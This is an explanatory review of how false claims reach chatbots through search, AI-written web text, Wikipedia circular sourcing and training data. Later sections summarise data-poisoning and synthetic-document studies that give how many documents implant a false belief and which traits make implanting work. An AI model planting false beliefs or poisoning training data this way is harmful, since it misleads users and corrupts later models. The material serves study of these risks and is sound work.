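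Research on real questions supports this. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, reports that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that having fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers. People have usually been refuting popular falsehoods for years, so a model can both learn the refutations in training and find them by searching. This agrees with Koopman and Zuccon's finding that ordinary web passages mostly made models less likely to endorse psychological myths.

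Data voids can also exist in one language but not another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only refutation was in Turkish. A chatbot found it and summarised it for him in English. But the language of the question can also bias the answer. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. The researchers saw the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

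### Before and after a fact check

If chatbots get new claims wrong because refutations are missing, they should make fewer mistakes once a refutation appears. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a test of this in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact check, then asked it again afterwards.

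In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover several models. Five of the six later entries are earlier mistakes that continued. The other is a new error by Grok, which had at first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, Grok corrected this but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

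The fall from 33 to six may overstate what fact checks achieve. A model's answers vary, so some wrong answers would become right on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. Other news organisations may also have published corrections in the meantime. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its list. A fairer test would be to ask the same questions twice about similar claims that nobody had yet checked.

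There is more direct evidence that the fact checks helped. Grok and one version of Gemini cited Full Fact's articles when correcting their answers about a fake picture of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament. Before publication, another Gemini answer had included the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with supporting links to the kind of fake news article that Full Fact often debunks. The links in these answers show what the chatbots had picked up from the web.

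Most of the errors had little to do with missing refutations. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 involved pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated photograph of a broken aircraft window that three models accepted as real. All five continuing errors also involved pictures or videos. To correct this kind of mistake, a chatbot must match the picture in the question to a written fact check.

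OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a channel for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. These are reasonable objections to treating the errors as typical of everyday use. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before they existed.

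### Foreign propaganda

In NPR's experiment, most of the chatbots' answers were correct. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to test chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

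The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these counted as a complete failure, and anything in between counted as "muddled". All six chatbots rejected the false premise of the question about the monastery.

Meta AI gave one muddled answer about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped earlier would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable magazine without that caveat.

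NPR also compared the chatbots with four ordinary search engines, this time counting only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. This standard is generous because a page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

Overall, the AI summaries above search results debunked the stories more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots, and they failed completely more often than the search engines. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on a small number of answers.

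The experiment doesn't explain why summaries are worse. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers were grounded in search results, which is little protection if the results are false. A summary can also add its own errors. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. This matters for popular falsehoods because people see a summary even if they were only looking for a link.

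Google and DuckDuckGo argued that the questions were rare and don't reflect normal use. That is true, and 15 stories are too few to rank the chatbots. But data voids are most likely for questions about obscure claims, so an average over everyday searches would hide the problem.

The stories in the experiment were up to seven months old, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. NewsGuard's regular audits are harder in this respect. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that these audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and that as refutations appear, models begin to cite them. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots in the 2025 audit gave false information in 35% of their answers on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. Many chatbots had declined to answer such questions in 2024, but in 2025 they answered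 all of them.

NPR's experiment differed from the audit in its questions, its scoring and the age of the claims, so comparing their figures doesn't establish that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026. Taken with Full Fact's results, though, the figures fit the idea that chatbots are most likely to repeat a false story in its first days, when few refutations exist. All three tests involved recent news, so applying this idea to decades-old myths is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one.

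### Do search systems favour AI-written pages?

The arithmetic of data voids assumed that a search treats all relevant pages equally. If search systems favour AI-written pages, a chatbot's mistake is more likely to turn up in later searches.

Sunhao Dai and colleagues tested whether search systems favor AI-written text in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024). They had a language model rewrite human-written documents without changing their meaning, then compared how search systems ranked the two versions in response to a question. Systems that use neural networks to compare meanings tended to rank the AI-written version higher. Older systems that match keywords did not. Dai and colleagues suggest that AI rewriting removes some of the noise in human prose, which makes a document's meaning easier for a neural network to match to a question.

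Suppose that AI-written pages make up a share *a* of the relevant pages, and that each is *w* times as likely to appear in the results as a human-written page. Their share of the results is then:

*w* × *a* ÷ (*w* × *a* + 1 − *a*)

If 10% of the pages are AI-written and each is twice as likely to appear as a human-written page, they make up about 18% of the results. Commercial search engines also rank pages by other factors, such as a site's reputation, which could cancel or increase this advantage.

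A preference for AI-written pages doesn't necessarily favour falsehoods. If 30% of human-written pages about the 10% myth support it, but only 5% of AI-written ones do, the same preference lowers the share of supporting pages in the results from 27.5% to 25.5%. It may therefore make results about well-known myths more accurate, since chatbots usually reject those myths. The danger is greater in a data void, where AI-written pages may all copy the same mistake.

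Chatbots have picked up each other's mistakes. In March 2023, James Vincent reported in The Verge that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had wrongly told people that Google had shut down Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. The story began as a joke on the forum Hacker News, where someone also used ChatGPT to write a fake news report about the shutdown. A user asked Bard when it would shut down, and Bard replied that it already had, citing the forum. The user posted the answer on Twitter, a news site wrote about it, and Bing then cited the article as evidence that Bard had shut down.

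Google opened Bard to the public only a day before Vincent's article appeared, so very little had been written about its future. The news site had reported Bard's answer as a mistake, but Bing treated the report as confirmation. A page can therefore spread a falsehood in the retrieval loop even when its author is mocking it. Bing soon corrected its answer, and nothing suggests that many people believed the false one.

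Propagandists can fill a data void with far more pages than a forum joke produces. An article in Lawfare argues that the greater threat from AI is what models absorb and repeat, including material from state-backed sites that imitate real news outlets. At least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to publish more articles, according to NPR.

So far, chatbots don't seem to cite such sites unusually often. In NPR's experiment, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. Claude did cite state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, but it could also be that few reliable outlets had covered those stories, which would leave Claude with more state-aligned pages to cite and fewer refutations to find.

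## Common Crawl and Wikipedia: how much AI-written text future models may read

A false claim on a new web page can reach a chatbot through search within weeks. It can reach a later model through training only if it is in the text that a developer collects. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes the results. Three studies from 2026 estimated how much of the web is now written by AI, with headline figures of 24%, 10% and 35%.

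### Old pages and new pages

The 24% comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how many of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots contained text that a language model had written or edited. The 10% comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The 35% comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which used the Internet Archive instead and looked only at pages the Archive had just saved for the first time.

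| Pages counted | Date | Corrected for detector error? | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | Yes | 23.6% |
| All pages with enough text, English only | August 2026 | Yes | 32.8% |
| All English pages | July 2026 | No | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | No | 35% |
| English sites new to the Internet Archive | First half of 2025 | No | about 35% |

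Much of the web dates from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI's share of new pages is much higher than its share of all pages. The third and fourth rows give Pew's figures: the detector flagged 10% of all pages and 35% of newer ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of older pages, about 26% of the pages are newer ((10 − 1) ÷ (35 − 1)).

That calculation assumes that pages with a publication date are typical, which is doubtful. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random subset.

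The two 35% figures are a year apart and count different things, so they don't confirm each other. Dolezal and colleagues took only one page from each site, so a dog-walking business counted as much as a national newspaper. AI text is more common on small sites, so this method probably gave a higher figure than a random sample of new pages would have.

AI-written text's share of all pages is still catching up with its share of new ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They also cite research by the company Graphite showing that AI's share of newly published English articles had been roughly level since early 2025, at nearly half. Even if that share stays level, AI's share of all pages will keep growing as new pages accumulate.

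### Same archive, same detector, different answers

The first and third rows disagree even though both studies measured all pages, old and new, in snapshots of the same archive taken a month apart. They also used the same detector, a free program called Open Pangram. The difference between old and new pages therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. The gap for English pages is even wider than the gap between the headline figures, at 32.8% against 10%.

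The estimates differ partly because of which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the pages in the archive. They also stripped out menus and other standard text before running the detector, while Bestvater and colleagues used all the text on the page. Visokay and colleagues say the same detector would flag roughly 13–19% of English pages without these two steps. Pew's 10% lies below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

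The remaining gap may come from the teams using different cutoffs for counting a page as AI-written. Open Pangram gives each text a score, and the researchers choose the cutoff. On English pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's cutoff flagged about 1% and Visokay's flagged 4.5%. A cutoff that wrongly flags more human pages will usually catch more AI-written ones too.

### Correcting for detector error

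A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some pages that people wrote, and it misses some that AI wrote. If *p* is the true share of AI-written pages, the share that the detector flags is:

flagged share = detection rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

The detection rate is the share of AI-written pages it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags. Solving for *p* gives the corrected estimate:

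*p* = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector with a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72.5% flags 20% of a set of English pages, the corrected share of AI-written pages is 22.8%, because the detector missed more AI-written pages than it wrongly flagged human-written ones. On pages that mix English with another language, Open Pangram's false-positive rate was 28.5%. If it flagged 35% of those pages, the corrected share would be 14.8% at the same detection rate.

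Visokay and colleagues found the false-positive rates by running Open Pangram on snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text, and counting every flag as a mistake. To check whether the flags were mistakes, they gave 20,100 of the old pages to a stronger commercial detector. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which of today's web pages AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues had to use test collections of texts of known origin. Open Pangram's training data included part of one collection, and its results on the rest were suspiciously good. Without that collection, its detection rate for fully AI-written English fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. In other languages it was only 36.3%, measured mostly on the output of models from 2023.

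Their full method estimates the error rates and the share of AI text together. It lets the error rates vary by language, and lets the false-positive rate also vary by page length and site type. It then weights the results to match the whole snapshot. The estimated share of AI text is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9–24.4%.

That interval understates the uncertainty because Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates changed only once after 2021. When they assumed no change at all, the estimate was 27.7%, though this version fitted the data much worse. When they let the false-positive rate drift continuously in a small trial, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more mistakes by the detector, and the data alone can't always separate the two.

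A second detector was meant to help with this, but it was nearly useless on web pages. In recent snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the 24% figure depends largely on one program.

Still, most of the rise is probably real. Bestvater and colleagues counted features of AI prose without using a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in 2023 to 11.2 in 2026, and words such as "delve" and "tapestry" became more than twice as common. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, so the counts can't show what share of pages is AI-written, but they are further evidence that the share has grown.

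### Where the AI text is

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the other sites that link to it. The top tier includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the European Union. The two lowest tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon.

AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier and 27.5% in the least central. The two least central tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since 2021. Less central pages were still more likely to contain AI text when Visokay and colleagues compared pages of similar length, language and type of web address. AI text also appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

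A developer's choice of sources therefore changes how much AI text a model is trained on. If 80% of a corpus came from the most central tier and 20% from the least central, about 15% of its pages would contain AI text. Reversing the proportions would raise this to 24%. Many developers filter web text for quality, but a filter that scores polished prose highly could favour AI text over an amateur's own writing.

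Choosing prominent sites reduces the share of AI-written text but does not eliminate it. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) also tested press releases from United Nations country teams. A commercial detector rated as many as 20% of the 2024 releases as more likely than not to be AI-written, up from 1.6% in 2022. Some of these may be machine translations of human-written text.

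Counting pages may also understate how much AI text a model reads, because AI text appears to be more common on longer pages, which give the model more words to learn from. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with at least 300 words contain AI text, compared with 15% of those with fewer than 150, but they had to assume that the detector misses the same proportion at every length.

Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login or inside an app, and it misses many social media posts. Besides web pages, developers train models on books, computer code and text they have licensed or generated themselves.

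### What a 24% share would do to the training loop

These figures put a rough limit on one part of the training loop, in which a model's text goes onto the web and into a later model without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose 24% of the pages about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains are AI-written. If the share of those AI-written pages that support the myth rises by 10 percentage points, the share among all the pages rises by 2.4 points (10 × 0.24).

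If the next model reproduced its corpus exactly, its support for the myth would also rise by 2.4 points. The model after that would add 0.6 points, and the total would approach 10 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or 13.2 points. Text passing from model to model would then amplify the original rise by about a third, which is worrying but far from a runaway loop.

The real value could be lower, because the 24% includes pages that people wrote and a chatbot edited. If someone writes that humans use only 10% of their brains and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the myth came from the person. Post-training also suppresses some of what a model learns from its corpus.

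It could also be higher. A small change in the corpus sometimes has a large effect, because a model's answer may switch from the truth to the myth when the balance between them in the corpus shifts, as in the TruthfulQA example. The 24% figure is also an average over every subject. In a data void, AI could have written nearly all the pages, which would bring *a* close to 1. None of the three studies sorted pages by subject, so *a* is unknown for the 10% myth or any other.

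### Is the web becoming less accurate?

AI text strengthens a myth only if it supports the myth more often than human text does. It may well support famous myths less often, unless most of the AI pages were written in response to requests that assumed the myth was true.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web was becoming less accurate as AI text spread. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to pick out up to five checkable claims from each site, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. The researchers compared the share of refuted claims with the amount of AI text for each month from August 2022 to May 2025.

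Months with more AI text had slightly fewer refuted claims, but the correlation (−0.19) was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 27% of the time. Most Americans surveyed for the same study expected AI to make the web less accurate.

The test was small. Each annotator checked claims from five articles, and The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* calculates that this covered roughly 250websites. If they were spread evenly over 33 months, each month had seven or eight sites and at most 38 claims, so one extra false claim would raise a month's error rate by nearly three percentage points. Random variation of this size pulls a correlation towards zero. Even without that problem, a correlation of −0.19 across 33 monthly values is compatible with a true correlation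 anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.2.

Comparing months is also an indirect way to answer the question, because other things about the web changed between 2022 and 2025. Comparing error rates on AI-written and human-written pages from the same month would have been more informative. Dolezal and colleagues made that kind of comparison for tone and subject matter but did not report one for accuracy.

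The test was also bound to miss some kinds of misinformation. The instructions told GPT-4o-mini to leave out opinions and vague statements, and a claim counted as an error only if reliable evidence contradicted it. A page saying that a supplement "may help unlock your brain's hidden potential" might contribute no claims, or one that an annotator would mark as lacking evidence. Jonas Dolezal acknowledged this limitation. The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI could be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims".

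A larger version of the test would still provide little evidence about popular falsehoods in particular. The test gave equal weight to a restaurant's wrong opening date and a myth that millions of people believe, although the myth is far more likely to appear on other pages and accumulate in a training corpus.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were, on average, 33% more similar in meaning to one another than human-written pages were. They connect this with model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained on earlier models' output. If AI-written pages also share mistakes, those mistakes would be more consistent than human ones and therefore easier for a model to learn. But the researchers compared the general content of pages, which can be similar without sharing errors.

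### Circular sourcing on Wikipedia

Volunteers check each other's writing on Wikipedia, so one might expect it to resist errors better than most of the web. But it is also a standard source of training data, so a false claim that gets past its editors can spread widely. False claims were already spreading from Wikipedia before chatbots existed.

One example is an alternative name for the rhyme-as-reason effect, people's tendency to judge a saying as more accurate when it rhymes. In experiments, people rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks". In July 2013 an anonymous user added the name "Eaton–Rosen phenomenon" to the effect's Wikipedia article without citing a source. The user appears to have invented the name, and writers outside the scientific literature then began to use it.

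Circular sourcing starts when someone adds an unsupported claim to Wikipedia and a journalist or blogger copies it without saying where it came from. An editor who later looks for a source finds the article or blog post and cites it in Wikipedia as evidence, although it only repeats Wikipedia's own claim. Editors eventually noticed the problem with "Eaton–Rosen", and the Wikipedia article now describes the name as an error.

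Language models can lengthen the circle and make it harder to trace. When a model is trained on Wikipedia and on pages that copied from it, the same name appears many times in the training data, with nothing to show that every use comes from one edit. If the model then gives the name in an answer and someone publishes that answer, an editor can find one more source for it. Bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal, so even requiring reputable publications as sources would not always break the circle.

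A made-up name for a real effect does little harm, and few people have had reason to repeat this one. As in search, obscure claims are at greater risk than famous myths because the first source an editor finds may be the only one.

### AI-written articles in Wikipedia

Brooks and colleagues looked for AI text in 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They used two detectors and set each to flag no more than about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when AI writing was rare. One detector flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the 1% expected to be false positives leaves 4.36%, which they treat as a minimum because it excludes any AI-written articles the detector missed.

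The two detectors flagged the same new articles far more often than they would have by chance. One flagged 156 and the other 96, with 45 in common, whereas unrelated errors would have produced an overlap of about five. Among the older articles, where every flag was presumably a mistake, they flagged none in common.

The flagged articles were generally worse. They had about two-thirds as many footnotes per sentence as new English articles overall, and roughly a fifth as many outgoing links per word. This makes their claims harder to check and gives readers fewer ways to find better information.

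Brooks and colleagues then read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged, along with their editing histories. Eight advertised something, such as a restaurant or a winery. One of these, about an estate in the United Kingdom, cited a link labelled "fictional", and the moderator who deleted it noted that the house was for sale. Eight more pushed a political point of view.

Five of those were about Albanian history and came from a single user, who had changed the outcome of one conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" in an existing article. An hour later, the user created a new article about the conflict, which the detectors flagged as AI-written. Wikipedia's community removed the user's flagged articles and banned the user for operating several accounts. The propaganda came from a person, and AI probably just made it quicker to write.

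Other flagged articles were well organised and had good references. Their writers seemed to know a lot about narrow subjects, such as fungi or Indian cuisine, and to use a language model as a writing tool. Filtering out all AI text as bad would remove some useful articles.

Moderators or automated tools had already put warnings on most of the 45 articles, including a warning that the text might come from a language model. This is encouraging, but articles that two detectors flag are likely also the easiest for human editors to spot. An article with fluent prose, plausible references and one false claim would be much more likely to remain online.

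The measurement is also more than two years old and covers only one month's new articles. Older articles make up most of the Wikipedia text a model reads, and Brooks and colleagues did not measure how much AI-written text had been added to them.

### Translation and smaller languages

An error can pass from one language edition of Wikipedia to another. Brooks and colleagues found a prolific contributor to the Italian edition who had translated 57 articles from French, all of which one detector flagged as AI-written. Machine translation of a good article can be useful, but if a model wrote the original and invented a fact, the translation repeats it in another language, and the two pages look like separate sources.

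Some Wikipedia editions already depend heavily on automation. Brooks and colleagues note that the Swedish edition and the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, contain millions of automatically created pages. A mistake would probably have more influence in Cebuano than in Swedish. There is much less other text in Cebuano, so its Wikipedia could make up a large part of what a model learns the language from.

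Researchers also know least about AI text in smaller languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages with no English contain AI text, about half the share for English pages, but reasonable changes to their method gave figures from 13% to 18%. The estimate combines all languages except English, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages absent from the collections used to test the detector. AI could therefore have written most of the recent text in a particular language even if the average is low.

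## "Vegetative electron microscopy": how a repeated error settles in a model

It is usually hard to tell whether an error on a web page has ended up in the models trained on that page. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is easier to trace than most errors because the phrase is so odd. Scientists use scanning electron microscopy to take pictures of very small things, but there is no vegetative kind. The phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several language models have learned it.

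### Two accidents, decades apart

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers printed in two columns in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s. In one of them, the left column mentions a "vegetative cell wall", and "electron microscopy" appears opposite it in the right column. The software that digitised the pages apparently read across the columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".

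The phrase appeared again in 2017 and 2019, in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. This time the likely cause was a translation error, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The phrase could therefore have arisen independently of the old scans.

In November 2022 a Russian chemist used PubPeer, a forum where scientists discuss published papers, to point out the phrase in a Springer Nature paper. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the paper matched an advertisement selling authorship, and that the publisher retracted it in 2024. Elsevier at first defended another paper's use of the phrase. Its editor took the phrase to mean "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper had used the method on bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction. An expert who assumes a phrase means something can usually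 find a meaning for it, which is one way such errors get past review.

### Which models completed the phrase

By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. To find out whether language models had learned it too, Snoswell and colleagues had them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also appeared in output from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so it had persisted through several generations of models and was not limited to one developer.

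They then compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on how the models behaved rather than on finding the scans in the archive. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so GPT-2 might not have memorised the phrase even if it had been trained on the same pages.

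The test is also weak evidence about everyday use. Freethink reports that the prompts came from the 1950s papers, and a passage from one of those is a very strong cue for the nonsense phrase. A model that completes the passage with that phrase might still write "scanning electron microscopy" when a chemist asks for help with a new paper, because the correct term is far more common.

### Did models put the phrase into new papers?

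Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and that a network of fraudsters had then copied it from machine-written text. The test supports only the first part of this theory, because it shows that some models could produce the phrase but not that any author got it from one. Freethink nevertheless writes that the test has "seemingly proven his theory right".

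The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, so people could evidently make the mistake without it. The phrase became more common in the 2020s as language models spread, but fraudulent papers often contain text copied from one another, and the same translation error can recur. Most of the papers Magazinov first found had authors from Iran. This fits a Farsi typing or translation error better than the influence of a model used worldwide, although translation software could have played a part.

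There is fairly good evidence that models learned the phrase from the web, but it is only a guess that they have since put it back into the literature. Drafts or chat logs could show whether they did.

### Why the error is hard to remove

Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes of data, more than most researchers outside large companies can search. Many developers also keep their training data secret. Deleting every page that contains the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, as Snoswell and colleagues point out. The completion test works only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

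Cleaning the data doesn't repair a model that has already learned the error. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In one experiment, they then trained the models further on text that didn't mention the countries in these statements. The models gave the false capitals in response to 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and 146 afterwards. Training on the correct capitals, however, did suppress the false answers.

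Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and suggest that it may now be permanent. That seems too pessimistic for this phrase, though an error that nobody has noticed is more likely to last. Later models can learn of the mistake from the group's article and the news coverage, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are long out of date.

### How much false text is enough?

A very small amount of false text can change a model's answers. Alber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had replaced part of a training corpus with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the corpus increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same.

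A share of 0.001% is one word in 100,000. In a corpus of a trillion words, that would be 10 million words, or 20,000 documents of 500 words each. Because most of a corpus has nothing to do with medicine, the same share could be a large part of its text about one drug.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured the effect of false documents more directly. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

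The trained model generally began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that making the documents more consistent and more direct about the false fact made the model much more likely to adopt it, while making them more realistic had a much smaller effect. It made no clear difference whether the claims were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or no institution. This is evidence against the idea that models automatically give more weight to reliable sources, though Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that they sometimes do.

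### How firmly a model holds a false fact

A model could learn to recite a false sentence without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave models tasks where the false fact mattered but did not appear in the question. For example, they had the cake model write code for a smart oven and estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. They also told models that their recent training had contained something false, and had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns.

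Most of the plausible false facts passed these tests. The models used them in practical tasks and defended them in the debate. More reasoning time made almost no difference, and the false facts were at least as persistent in larger models as in smaller ones. Variety in the documents barely affected answers to direct questions, but it made models much more likely to apply the false fact elsewhere.

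Plausibility, measured as the probability the model gave the false answer before training, explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. Belief in claims that contradicted basic science was fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, rather than the correct inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

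The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents can't be carried over to popular falsehoods, even though these are usually plausible too. The plausible facts in the experiment were mostly obscure, such as a supposed property of Roman concrete, and the model's earlier training data probably contained little text that contradicted them. Half the new training material also concerned a single claim, and none of the documents written for it disputed that claim. In ordinary pretraining, the 10% myth about the brain appears among billions of other pages, many of which contradict it.

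False text in a prompt affects a model less deeply than false text in its training data. Slocum and colleagues found that models would use a false fact from their instructions but often gave it up when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to overcome this by training a small model to accept any fact in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 false facts, the model accepted new ones in 86% of answers to simple questions, but it still abandoned them under pressure more often than models trained on documents about the particular fact. It should therefore be easier to argue a chatbot out of a falsehood it retrieved than one it learned in training.

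### When true and false statements compete

Most popular falsehoods share the corpus with the truth. In Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical problems, a coherent false rule held its own against the truth when both were equally common. Errors that followed no pattern did worse, as these results for a model with 86 million parameters show:

| Random wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct share if the model copied the corpus | Actual correct share |
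|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The model gave the correct solution more weight than its frequency would justify, probably because it could not predict which error would come next. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the model favored whichever solution was more common. Krestnikov found that models rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

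The same seems to hold outside mathematics. Krestnikov made false versions of Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing names, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and false text preferred the true paragraph only 46–49% of the time. But coherent falsehoods don't always do as well as the truth. Models slightly preferred the truth to one false rule, which changed only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. All the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

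Repetition also matters within a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models conflicting information from different invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but simply repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

### The story can outlast the number

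A popular falsehood often combines a story with a specific detail, and a model may retain one without the other. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires deliberately.

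The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers about the fires from models trained on the posts. It appeared in three answers from models trained on corrected versions and in one from models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of these answers.

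Tian and Rizoiu then wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led models to repeat that claim in 8 of 12 answers when the number was 183, and in 7 of 12 when it was the correct 24. Passages that used 183 but described the legal action correctly never led models to repeat the claim. The samples are small and cover one claim, but they suggest that correcting the figure in a myth may do little. For example, a model could stop repeating the 10% figure and still produce the claim that most of the brain is unused.

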